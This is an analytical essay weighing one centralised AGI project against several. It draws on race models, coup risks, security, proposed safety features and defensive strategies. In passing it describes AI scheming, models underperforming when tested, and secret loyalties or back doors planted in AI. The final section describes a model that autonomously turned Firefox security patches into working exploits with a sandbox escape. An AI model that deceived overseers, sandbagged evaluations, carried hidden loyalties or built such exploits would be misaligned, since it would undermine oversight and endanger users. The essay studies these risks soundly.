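| Half from a flaw they share, half from separate flaws | 1.0 | 3.0 | 39.9 |
| Entirely from a flaw they share | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A 1 in 10 chance that safety is hard, in which case each developer has a 10 per cent risk | 1.0 | 4.1 | 10.0 |

A single project is safer than five developers only if its own risk is below their combined risk. The threshold is 4.9 per cent if the developers share no flaw, and 3 per cent if half of the risk comes from a shared flaw. If all of the risk is shared, the project has to be safer than any one developer to be the safer option.

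The last row accounts for uncertainty about how hard it is to build safe AI. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it is easy, the total risk from even a hundred developers can't exceed 10 per cent. With five developers, however, this uncertainty hardly changes the result.

### One safe system or one dangerous one

Every model so far has assumed that one dangerous AI is enough to cause a disaster and that nobody can stop it. People who favour several projects sometimes assume the opposite, that one safe AI is enough to protect everybody. Disaster then requires every project to fail, which has probability *f*^*n* if each of the *n* projects fails independently with probability *f*. If each project has a 40 per cent chance of making its AI safe, a single project fails 60 per cent of the time, but five projects all fail less than 8 per cent of the time.

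In the debate over a single Western project, one advocate of this view said that a single responsible developer could help everyone else by finding and sharing a way to make AI safe, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous behaviour, or proving that a company can be both careful and profitable. An opponent thought that the first achievement would have a 75 per cent chance of making a real difference to the risk of catastrophe, the second 30 per cent and the third 20 per cent. The opponent also doubted that companies would share a safety method if it meant giving valuable secrets to competitors.

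The main reply is that each project is like another draw from an urn containing safe and dangerous AIs. Drawing a safe one first may not help much if somebody else draws a dangerous one three months later, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. On this view, the best policy is to start projects rarely, inspect each AI carefully, and use the safe ones for research that makes the next AI more likely to be safe.

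We can put both positions into one formula. Let *x* be the probability that disaster follows when some projects succeed and others fail. The total risk is then

*f*^*n* + *x*[1 − *f*^*n* − (1 − *f*)^*n*]

In the urn argument *x* is close to 1, and *x* is 0 if one safe AI protects everyone. Two projects are safer than one if *x* is less than a half, whatever the value of *f*. With five projects, the threshold for *x* depends on *f*. If each project has a 60 per cent chance of failing, five are safer than one as long as *x* is below 57 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, *x* must be below about 20 per cent.

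Extra projects are most useful when each is likely to fail. If each is likely to succeed, an extra project mostly adds another chance of failure, so defence must be very reliable to make up for it. Extra projects also help less if they share a flaw, because when every project fails for the same reason, no safe AI is left to protect anybody.

Nobody knows the value of *x* for AGI, and it may change over time. Evidence about the use of AI for defence comes from systems far weaker than AGI. The advocate of several projects thought that one good project probably counts for more at present, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world, and later judged that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

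### The vulnerable world

The urn comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in 2019 to describe inventions in general. In his version, humanity keeps drawing new technologies from an urn and can't put any back. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that draws it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the destruction of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless we leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which he thinks we are in now, governments can't reliably stop people from doing dangerous things, countries can't reliably act together, and people have very different motives. *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, a digest on the forum LessWrong, gives his definition of one kind of "black ball" as a technology so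 destructive and easy to use that a few people who want to cause devastation almost certainly will.

Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but nobody could be sure of that before physicists had studied the question. In *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, published in Aeon, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe imagine an "easy nuke" that anyone could have made from glass, metal and an electric current. Banning these materials would have been nearly impossible, and even if civilisation had collapsed and recovered, people would eventually have rediscovered the method.

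This argument applies to users as much as developers. If a widely available AI could help anyone make a weapon easily, there would be millions of possible attackers, and even a tiny *p* could bring the total risk close to 1. If one million people each had a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 63 per cent. Having only one developer would not reduce this risk if it sold the ability to everyone, but the risk would fall if every developer withheld it, even if there were several.

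The hypothesis is conditional and doesn't establish that AI is a black ball. Bostrom and van der Merwe's remedy, an unprecedented degree of policing or global governance, is also dangerous, because a world authority strong enough to prevent every attack could become a catastrophic tyranny.

### Openness and close competition

Before he proposed the hypothesis, Bostrom examined how publishing research would affect the number of serious competitors. His 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers the release of code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expects openness to do more good than harm in the short term. His main worry is that openness would leave many developers with nearly equal abilities in the last stage before superintelligence.

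The leader in such a race can't pause to finish its safety work, because if that takes six months, a less careful team will overtake it. It also can't accept a safety method that makes its AI less effective, such as one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. In the race model, this is the case where *Δ*, the best team's lead over the second-best, is small.

Bostrom also considers whether a large number of AIs might keep one another in check. He sees several difficulties:

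- AIs built from the same published code may have the same flaw.
- AIs may cooperate with one another better than humans can with them.
- A balance of power among AIs may not last without a state strong enough to enforce it.

If having many AIs did help, he adds, it might be better for one developer to build them all and make sure they were evenly matched. A single project could therefore have some of the benefits of variety, although its AIs would probably be more alike than those built by independent companies.

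Openness reduces the chance that a small group will take over the future. It also lets outside researchers examine an AI's safety, which helps because developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about abilities. A firm commitment to share the benefits would lower enmity between teams, because each would expect to gain from a rival's success and so have less reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks the best option is partial openness, in which developers publish their safety methods, goals and plans but may withhold technical details that would help a competitor catch up.

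### Race models since 2025

In the 2013 race model, each team chooses its safety level once. Newer models let developers choose how fast to go, and their results suggest some alternatives to a monopoly.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins them all, but the earlier a company reaches the more advanced AI, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize. Safety knowledge accumulates, so a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

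The racing companies take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the pace that is best for all three together, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to match them, so only the rule's effect is a result of the model. That effect depends on safety knowledge growing steadily with time. If that knowledge didn't grow, going slowly would only prolong the danger.

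In this model, a single project would have the same reasons to go slowly as companies under the common rule, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the danger its research created. A rule binding every company could therefore achieve as much as a merger. Either way, the pace is the best one for the developers. Gan leaves out everyone else's losses, and counting them might make the right pace even slower.

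Partial measures reduce the risk much less. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety but could still choose its speed, the risk would fall only to 53.6 per cent. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down too, but by less. Adding companies makes each one go faster, as long as the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each new company adds its own danger, the companies may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

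Gan's result on openness seems to contradict Bostrom's. If every company publishes every discovery immediately, they all slow down to the pace of the common rule, because nobody can get ahead by hurrying and each company's research moves all of them closer to danger. Bostrom assumes that rivals with similar knowledge can still win by finishing first. As Gan acknowledges, real companies publish late and keep some research private, so Bostrom's assumption still applies to them. The catastrophe in Gan's model is also a loss of control, so the model leaves out the harm that instant publication could do by giving every discovery to people who want to misuse it.

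A national project with one foreign rival is closer to the situation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In its model, two firms continually choose their speed, from a complete pause to a full race, and risk disaster whenever the leader's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle. Racing can persist even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms do at full speed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a race between the United States and China could also lead to war.

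Gan summarises a two-firm model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which the firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. They find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can't see each other's capabilities. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing a rival's capabilities made the race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in that model made one choice and could not respond to one another afterwards. Two governments that want to slow down together for years each need to check that the other is keeping its word, so inspection is probably worth the risk of revealing who is ahead.

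## Arguments and expert advice on a single project

In the mathematical models, a single developer is safest when it has no competitors and uses the extra time well, but nobody can be sure that a real project would use it well. The fullest discussion is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, in which Davidson and Hadshar ask what would change if the United States merged its AGI projects or closed all but the leading one. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as American because they expect AGI to arrive too soon for developers elsewhere to catch up. Readers on LessWrong raised objections, some as useful as the original analysis.

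### The case for merging

Suppose that three American companies have equal shares of the country's computing power for AI. If the government merged them, they would no longer have to rush systems out to stay ahead of each other. The merged project could also train models with three times as much computing power as each company had. That extra power would be equivalent to nearly six months of progress if better chips and algorithms made computing ten times as effective each year, or a full year if they made it three times as effective.

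The project could then use its lead to improve safety. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it when necessary, for example to do more alignment work while AI systems are rapidly improving themselves.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show why developers need to be free to stop. In the model, a developer's safety range is the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the highest level it has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, other AI research raises the frontier, and tests measure the gap between them. If the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the developer has to slow down or stop. Knowing the danger does little good if competition makes that impossible. The paper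 uses the model to argue against a race between countries, but the model also supports removing domestic rivals.

Practical reasons might also make a single project easier to stop. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post pointed out that fewer people would need convincing. Another said that if researchers saw early signs of a model scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), a single project could study the problem before going further.

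One project also gives thieves fewer targets. When several companies hold equally capable models, a thief can attack the one with the worst security. So a government project that protected its weights only as well as the average company would still be an improvement.

### Competition at home

Davidson and Hadshar agree that a merger would reduce racing between American developers, but they aren't sure by how much. Teams inside the project might compete with one another, and the government could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety by giving companies incentives that a monopoly would lack: to look for faults in their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them appear responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

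The evidence that companies compete on safety is weak. One reader of the December 2024 post had seen no such competition in the year before it. Companies had shared little safety research that rivals could use in products, and some leading developers had no published safety policy. In 2025 the reader added that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that many customers, including the reader, had switched to these models because they were more capable.

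OpenAI had also withdrawn a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, which suggests that customers who notice a fault can get a company to correct it. But a model with dangerous aims might behave well in everyday use, so customers would have no reason to complain. In the discussion, the defender of the analysis accepted these points but doubted that an ordinary government-led project would do much better.

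### Competition with China

A country with a large lead can afford to slow down, so Davidson and Hadshar point out that speeding up American development could, paradoxically, reduce racing later. This works only if the leaders know how large their lead is and respond to it sensibly. They also describe several ways in which a merger might fail to produce a larger lead:

- China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it more efficiently.
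- Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might slow the American project.
- China might try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.
- A government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, even with a large lead.

Readers disagreed about whether a merger would speed up American development. One argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, failed training runs and team organisation, and that the best of several competing companies would probably make these decisions better than a single project. Another thought a monopoly could reach AGI sooner because it could charge customers high prices and pay researchers less.

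A third reader thought that slower progress would be the most important benefit of a merger. The reply was that bureaucracy slows useful work along with dangerous work, and that competent people should choose where to slow down. A project that was simply inefficient would also give foreign rivals time to catch up. The case for using a lead to work on safety depends on a project that moves fast at first and is then willing to wait, and few of the pressures on a government project would produce both.

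### Fewer targets and stronger attacks

*Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale for AI developers. At level five, a developer can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. In 2025, companies were generally at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it very unlikely that the companies could reach level four or five within a few months.

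A national project would have a larger security budget than any one company and could use the government's best protection. But Davidson and Hadshar expect it to attract more determined attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. One reader objected that they should compare projects at the same level of capability, because a model of a given quality is worth the same to a thief whoever owns it. They replied that if the United States merged its projects and put all its resources into one, China would have more reason to believe that AGI was decisive and that the Americans meant to dominate. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how Chinese leaders would think.

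A single project could also be harder to protect if it had more staff than the companies it replaced. In an example from Davidson and Hadshar's side of the discussion, three companies employ 100 people each, but the government, determined to win, gives the merged project a staff of 1,000. If each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 26 per cent with the three companies and 63 per cent with the project. Better vetting would have to cut each employee's risk by 70 per cent to make the project as safe as the companies. A merger that kept the staff at 300 or fewer wouldn't add this risk.

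A single project could be more secure than several, but several would be acceptable if each were secure enough. Replying to the reader who stressed the security of the weakest company, one of the pair expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to level four, and perhaps level five. The government could provide the protection itself or require companies to pay for it, though inspectors might find it hard to check whether a company had met the standard.

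Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and smaller states than from China. Better security stops weaker thieves, but China has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal the weights after a merger. The security argument therefore supports a project meant to prevent misuse more strongly than one meant to stay ahead of China.

### How one project could enable a coup

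People who seize power usually need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI could do much of their work. *AI-enabled coups* describes the loyal AI workforces, secret loyalties and hoarded capabilities that this makes possible.

According to Forethought's analysis of a Western project, a monopoly would make a coup easier. If several companies were competing, the leading company would lose customers if it kept its best system private while a competitor sold a similar one. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so a small group inside it could use a system far better than anything available to the courts, the press or the rest of the government.

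A secret loyalty is a hidden bias towards the interests of the developer or a small group. For example, an AI adviser might slightly favour the group in its recommendations, or a system might contain a back door that lets the group take control. Detecting a secret loyalty takes expertise and access, and a merger would leave fewer independent experts with both.

The project would also work more closely with the government, because a president can supervise one AI project more closely than five. Closer supervision might prevent accidents, but it would make the government and the project less independent of each other, so each would be a weaker check on the other.

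Having several companies does not rule out a secret loyalty. In a fierce race, a chief executive could claim there was no time for proper checks, then use the lack of checks to plant a secret loyalty in the company's AI. Davidson and Hadshar mention this possibility but still think a single project could probably hide one more easily.

They suggest several safeguards, although the last two were originally meant to stop the leader in a field of several projects from gaining complete dominance:

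- The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies.
- The project could publish its models' capabilities and its analysis of the risks.
- Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them.
- Outside inspectors could watch how the project trains and uses its models.
- The leading developer could have to sell the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best one.

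Effective computing counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold a year, the rule on selling weights would limit the leader's advantage to about a year. The rule works only if there are buyers, and thieves could steal the weights from any of them, so it would spread power but reduce security somewhat.

One reader thought that a monopolist would be eager to sell access to its best system because it could charge so much. The reply was that the monopolist could earn large profits from weaker models and keep the best one to itself. The reader agreed that this might happen but said the temptation to sell would remain strong. That temptation would be weaker for a project with ample government funding than for one that had to fund itself.

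The hardest problem is making a project obey its checks once it has enormous power, and Davidson and Hadshar have seen no convincing plan for this. Checks that operate early are therefore the most promising. For example, testing a system for secret loyalties is much more useful before the army and the civil service start to rely on it.

### "Very unclear", but probably harmful

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They expect it to intensify the race with China, and they think regulation could control most of the harm from competition between American companies.

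They also say they would change their minds if it turned out that the government could secure one project but not several, that regulation couldn't restrain separate companies, or that China lacked the chips to speed up in response. The same is true if somebody designed a project that reliably sold access to its AI and couldn't help a small group seize power.

Their conclusion also depends on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and many of their readers would put it higher. One reader objected that if humans lose control of AI, it no longer matters which humans controlled it before.

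Whether a single project is safer depends partly on how high the risk of losing control is to begin with. Suppose that a single project cuts this risk by 30 per cent but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 6 per cent, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10 per cent, it falls by 3 percentage points while the risk of dictatorship rises by 4, so the single project does more harm than good. If it starts at 40 per cent, it falls by 12 points, and the single project is clearly better.

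Those who replied said that a high risk of losing control doesn't settle the question, because a merger might increase that risk by provoking China. In that case, the 30 per cent cut in the example could instead be no cut at all, or an increase. One of them also thought it wasn't obvious that a human dictatorship would be better than rule by AI.

Some people favour planning a single project early because they think one is inevitable. Davidson and Hadshar agree that early planning would help if one is coming, but they doubt that one is. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can share the market and both profit. Governments can also direct private companies through contracts without merging them.

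They think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. But a well-run project and well-regulated companies both require a competent government. If a government can't regulate five companies, there is little reason to trust it with one project, so merging the companies wouldn't by itself solve the problem of bad regulation. One reader who had planned to write against a single project gave this as the main reason, because they expected the Trump administration to appoint somebody who didn't care about the dangers.

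### Centralising only the largest training runs

One possible compromise is for the project to do only the safety tests and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post described a more detailed version, in which more than five private companies would sell access to the models. The law would forbid the project from selling access itself, so it couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or use its profits for political influence.

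American companies would no longer race to do the largest training runs, but they would compete for customers. The project would still need to do some further training itself to test its models properly, and the proposal also allows it to build AI agents that do AI research. Those agents might be the most powerful systems in the country, and the project would have them before anyone else. The contributor accepted that somebody still had to show that rules could limit the project's power.

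The opposite compromise keeps several developers but requires each to get permission from a central body before training a much more capable model. One reader argued that regulation this strict amounts to centralisation. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that the two differ in who controls the technology. A regulator can refuse permission to train a system, but it doesn't own the best system in the country. In Gan's model of three companies, a common rule on speed reduced the risk as much as a merger would, which suggests that the government could get much of the safety benefit by requiring permission. The requirement would have to apply to every serious developer, including foreign ones if they were close behind.

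### Seven safety features

A government might create a single project regardless of what outside researchers advise. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make one safer if the United States puts AGI development under direct government control, without taking a position on whether it should. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Such interviews are a good source of ideas, but they can't show how many experts support each one.

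| Feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report on their models at regular intervals, each time training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability |
| Pause rules | Staff can halt training at once, and a model passes each checkpoint only after its developers show that it is safe |
| Board | Civilian experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve or reject large training runs and new internal uses of AI |
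| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts follow foreign progress and prepare for international crises |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping agreements on AI |
| Plan for automated research | The project limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they speed up development |

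The pause rules make it much easier to stop than to continue. Any technical employee, even a junior one, who suspected an immediate and extreme danger could have training halted by telling one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, so it couldn't influence them. Employees would justify the halt to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. Only a supermajority of the board could let a model pass a checkpoint, such as the start of training or its first use inside the project.

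These rules deliberately give many people the power to stop the project. A nervous or disloyal employee could misuse that power, but the damage would be small if senior staff could restart training within hours. A mistaken decision to continue could be irreversible. Like the five-person vote in Bostrom's example, the rules protect against one person's overconfidence, unless the board members all make the same mistake.

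Hastings-Woodhouse borrows several features from existing institutions. Her board resembles the one that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. That board's five members need expert knowledge and Senate approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It can only advise, whereas hers could forbid a training run. Her emergency reports would copy a government system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

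She wants analysts of foreign progress to work separately from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's success to justify going faster. She is also cautious about letting AI do the research. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to supervise it, so she recommends a fixed limit on the speed-up.

Companies could adopt most of these features too. But a single project could set one standard for when to stop without losing business to a less careful competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A national project would escape this pressure from American companies but not from foreign ones.

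The weakest point is the science of showing that a system is safe. At each checkpoint, the developers must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe for a particular use. American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an advanced AI, and a model might perform below its abilities when it detects a test. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that researchers can't yet write full safety cases for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause. She thinks it should accept the delay, but a government that had founded the project to win a race might change the rules instead.

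The features also do more to prevent accidents than coups. Hastings-Woodhouse does not cover power concentration, apart from a plan for emergency shutdowns or military intervention if insiders try to seize power. To limit the board's power, she restricts it as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of AI to the rest of the government. A board that can judge only whether a model is safe to run might have no authority to stop a president from using the model to seize power. Regular tests for secret loyalties and inspectors who answer to Congress or the courts would address that danger more directly.

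### An international project

Forethought's design for an international project would divide control among governments to reduce the dangers of a monopoly. The project would offer cheap access to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse's project would belong to one government, and its geopolitics division would deal with countries outside the project.

An international project that included China could end the race between American and Chinese projects. No government can regulate that race, whereas the American government can regulate competition between its own companies. In the discussion with Davidson and Hadshar, a defender of their analysis therefore thought the case for merging American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging American ones, but considered cooperation between the two countries very unlikely. An international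 project without China would leave the race in place, though offering other countries cheap access would give them less reason to enter it.

Sharing control could also make a coup harder, because officials from several countries would have to cooperate with it or fail to notice it. But shared control could paralyse decisions, and members with different ideologies might struggle to dominate the project. The project would be cautious if any government could veto continuing it, but could be very dangerous if any government could veto stopping it.

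An international project would be harder to secure than a national one because it would have to admit staff from governments that a national project could treat as outsiders. One reader suspected that spies would pass everything the international project learned to secret national projects, which governments might support more seriously than the shared one. But the governments most able to steal the weights would have less reason to do so if they were already members.

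Another reader preferred a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition develops several AGIs in parallel and coordinates when they are trained. Each member would have its own system, and nobody would have a monopoly. The members would also have to trust one another's reports about what they were training.

### Would a national project start a race?

People who want the United States to reach AGI first often see its rivalry with China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this view by scoring how good each outcome is. The scores are the same for both countries, and the table shows those for the United States.

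| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 4 | 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this view underestimates the risks if both countries race, and they lower the payoff for that outcome from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice for a country that takes its rival's behaviour as fixed, so their case depends mainly on whether one country's choice affects the other's.

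Suppose that China would certainly race if the United States did. Restraint is then better for the United States if the chance that China would race even if the United States held back is below one third with the original numbers, or below two thirds with the revised number. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so these thresholds merely illustrate how much depends on China's response. They aren't sure that the United States should race even if China certainly would, because human extinction might be much worse than a Chinese victory.

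They also doubt that being first would give a country lasting control over its rivals. The country might need AI that is many steps ahead, not just slightly better, and rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the weights or sabotaging its data centres. A single project that kept its best models and most of its chips in one place would make sabotage more effective, although the government could reduce this danger by spreading the chips across several sites.

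Rendall and colleagues add that fear of losing could start a war. Military planners would find AI harder to count or measure than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A country that believed its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that this would happen. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and directly attacking a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous.

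These dangers weaken Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and then to accept American terms or submit to force. The plan also requires American leaders to care enough about safety to give up some of their lead, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

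A national project might not start a race. A government could merge the country's AI developers to slow them down, and China might then have less to fear. But in the best-known American proposal, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A defender of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis thought the United States was much more likely to create a project to beat China than to make AI safe.

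Whether such a project would start a race or only join one depends on what China is already doing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if fear of China keeps regulation weak. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under some conditions.

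China's public behaviour is limited evidence of whether it is racing, because a government could hide a serious project. But if China isn't racing, an openly competitive American project could give it a reason to start, creating much of the danger the project was supposed to address. If China is already racing in secret, American restraint would do less good, and the case for pooling resources would be stronger. Good intelligence about China should therefore come before a decision to merge.

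The project could also prepare to cooperate with other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that if it pauses because of a credible danger, the United States should tell China, provide evidence if it can, and seek a treaty. Her proposed verification laboratory would be outside the secret project so that it could work with other countries on ways to check compliance. One idea is to build controls into AI chips to block forbidden work. She cites one estimate that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concentrated effort, while the research organisation RAND expects developing and installing such controls could take several years. A government that started this work only after finding a danger might have nothing ready when it needed an agreement.

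## Arguments for spreading AI widely

Anyone who rejects a single project has to explain how a society could stay safe when many people have powerful AI. Supporters of wide deployment argue that society can strengthen its defences, that defenders benefit from having the same tools as attackers, that people learn from small failures how to prevent large ones, and that many holders of AI can keep one another in check. Most of this debate concerns misuse, and the arguments are weaker when the risk is losing control of the AI itself.

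### Strengthening society's defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should focus on resilience, a society's capacity to cope with harm. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, through measures such as licences for developers, bans on open-weight models and export controls on chips. A single project that did not share its AI would be an extreme form of nonproliferation.

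Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting advanced AI to a few developers creates single points of failure. If safety depends on keeping a model's weights secret, one theft removes the main protection, and people who relied on it will have prepared few others. If many applications run on the same model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research requires.

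A resilient society would put defences at several points between the AI and the harm. Someone who got advice from AI on making a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. These measures help whichever AI model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. But some of them are also chokepoints. Screening DNA orders does little good if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen.

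*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) had already called for more work of this kind, but as a complement to restrictions on AI. Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. Their 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely. To restrict a capability for longer, a government would have to control both open releases and rented access, and tighten its rules as training became cheaper. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls ineffective. Their estimate of a few months would not apply to a monopoly with no close rival.

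The two researchers think AI will put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they admit that the American government has done little to prepare. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, whereas building resilience takes money from Congress and work by thousands of organisations. A country could therefore decide against restrictions and never build the defences that were supposed to replace them.

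The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that focusing on keeping advanced models from criminals may divert money and attention from repairing weak computer systems. Governments can do both, however. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for resilience alongside measures to extend the American lead over China.

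Critics of the resilience argument reply that some attacks may be far cheaper than any defence. Nearly all the cost of a software repair is in developing it, because copying it costs almost nothing. But most of the cost of protection against a new virus comes from supplying it to each person, because everybody needs a mask, a vaccine or cleaner air. At $100 each, protecting 340 million Americans would cost $34 billion, while the attacker might have spent $100,000.

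A rich country can outspend its attackers many times over, so the resilience argument can hold even when defence costs more than attack. It fails if a defence costs more than people will pay, takes too long to build or doesn't exist. Bostrom's "easy nuke" is the extreme case, because nobody could protect every city against it. Nobody has shown that AI will make anything so destructive so easy, but according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern.

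The risk of losing control of AI is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. They call it speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Most of the policies they recommend, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help either way. But they acknowledge that open model releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would encourage such releases cautiously and be ready to change course. However, a government that changes course can stop future releases but can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

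### Giving defenders better tools

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to shift the balance from attack towards defence by speeding up technologies that protect people, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. This programme is called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) adds that the acceleration should be decentralised and democratic. He distrusts plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site).

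Some tools, such as air filters, can only protect people, but an AI model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. Which side gains more depends on how good the model is, who uses it first and how quickly repairs reach users.

Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. A defender searches first and repairs every flaw it finds, then an attacker looks for the rest. If the defender finds each flaw with probability *d* and the attacker with probability *k*, independently, the chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is 1 − [1 − *k*(1 − *d*)]^10. The table gives this chance in per cent.

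| Defender's chance of finding each flaw | Attacker's chance of finding each flaw | Chance that the attacker finds an unrepaired flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 61 |
| 50 | 50 | 94 |
| 90 | 90 | 61 |
| 99 | 99 | 9 |
| 10 | 90 | Almost 100 |

When both sides use the same model, moderate improvements to it help the attacker, who needs only one flaw, but further improvements help the defender, who eventually leaves almost no flaws to find. The defender does worst when only the attacker has a good model. If both used the same model, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would make the defender safer than the table shows.

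The calculation also assumes that a repair protects everybody as soon as the defender writes it. In reality, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, publishes repairs in its public code before it sends them to users. The delay is called the patch gap, and an attacker can use it to study the repair and work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could do this. They used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which worked through the attack by itself:

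1. It read the public changes to Firefox's code and picked out the security repairs.
2. It worked out which flaws these repairs fixed and how to exploit them in the version people were still using.
3. It escaped the sandbox, the isolated process in which the browser runs web pages, through another flaw that nobody had yet made public.
4. It built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened it.

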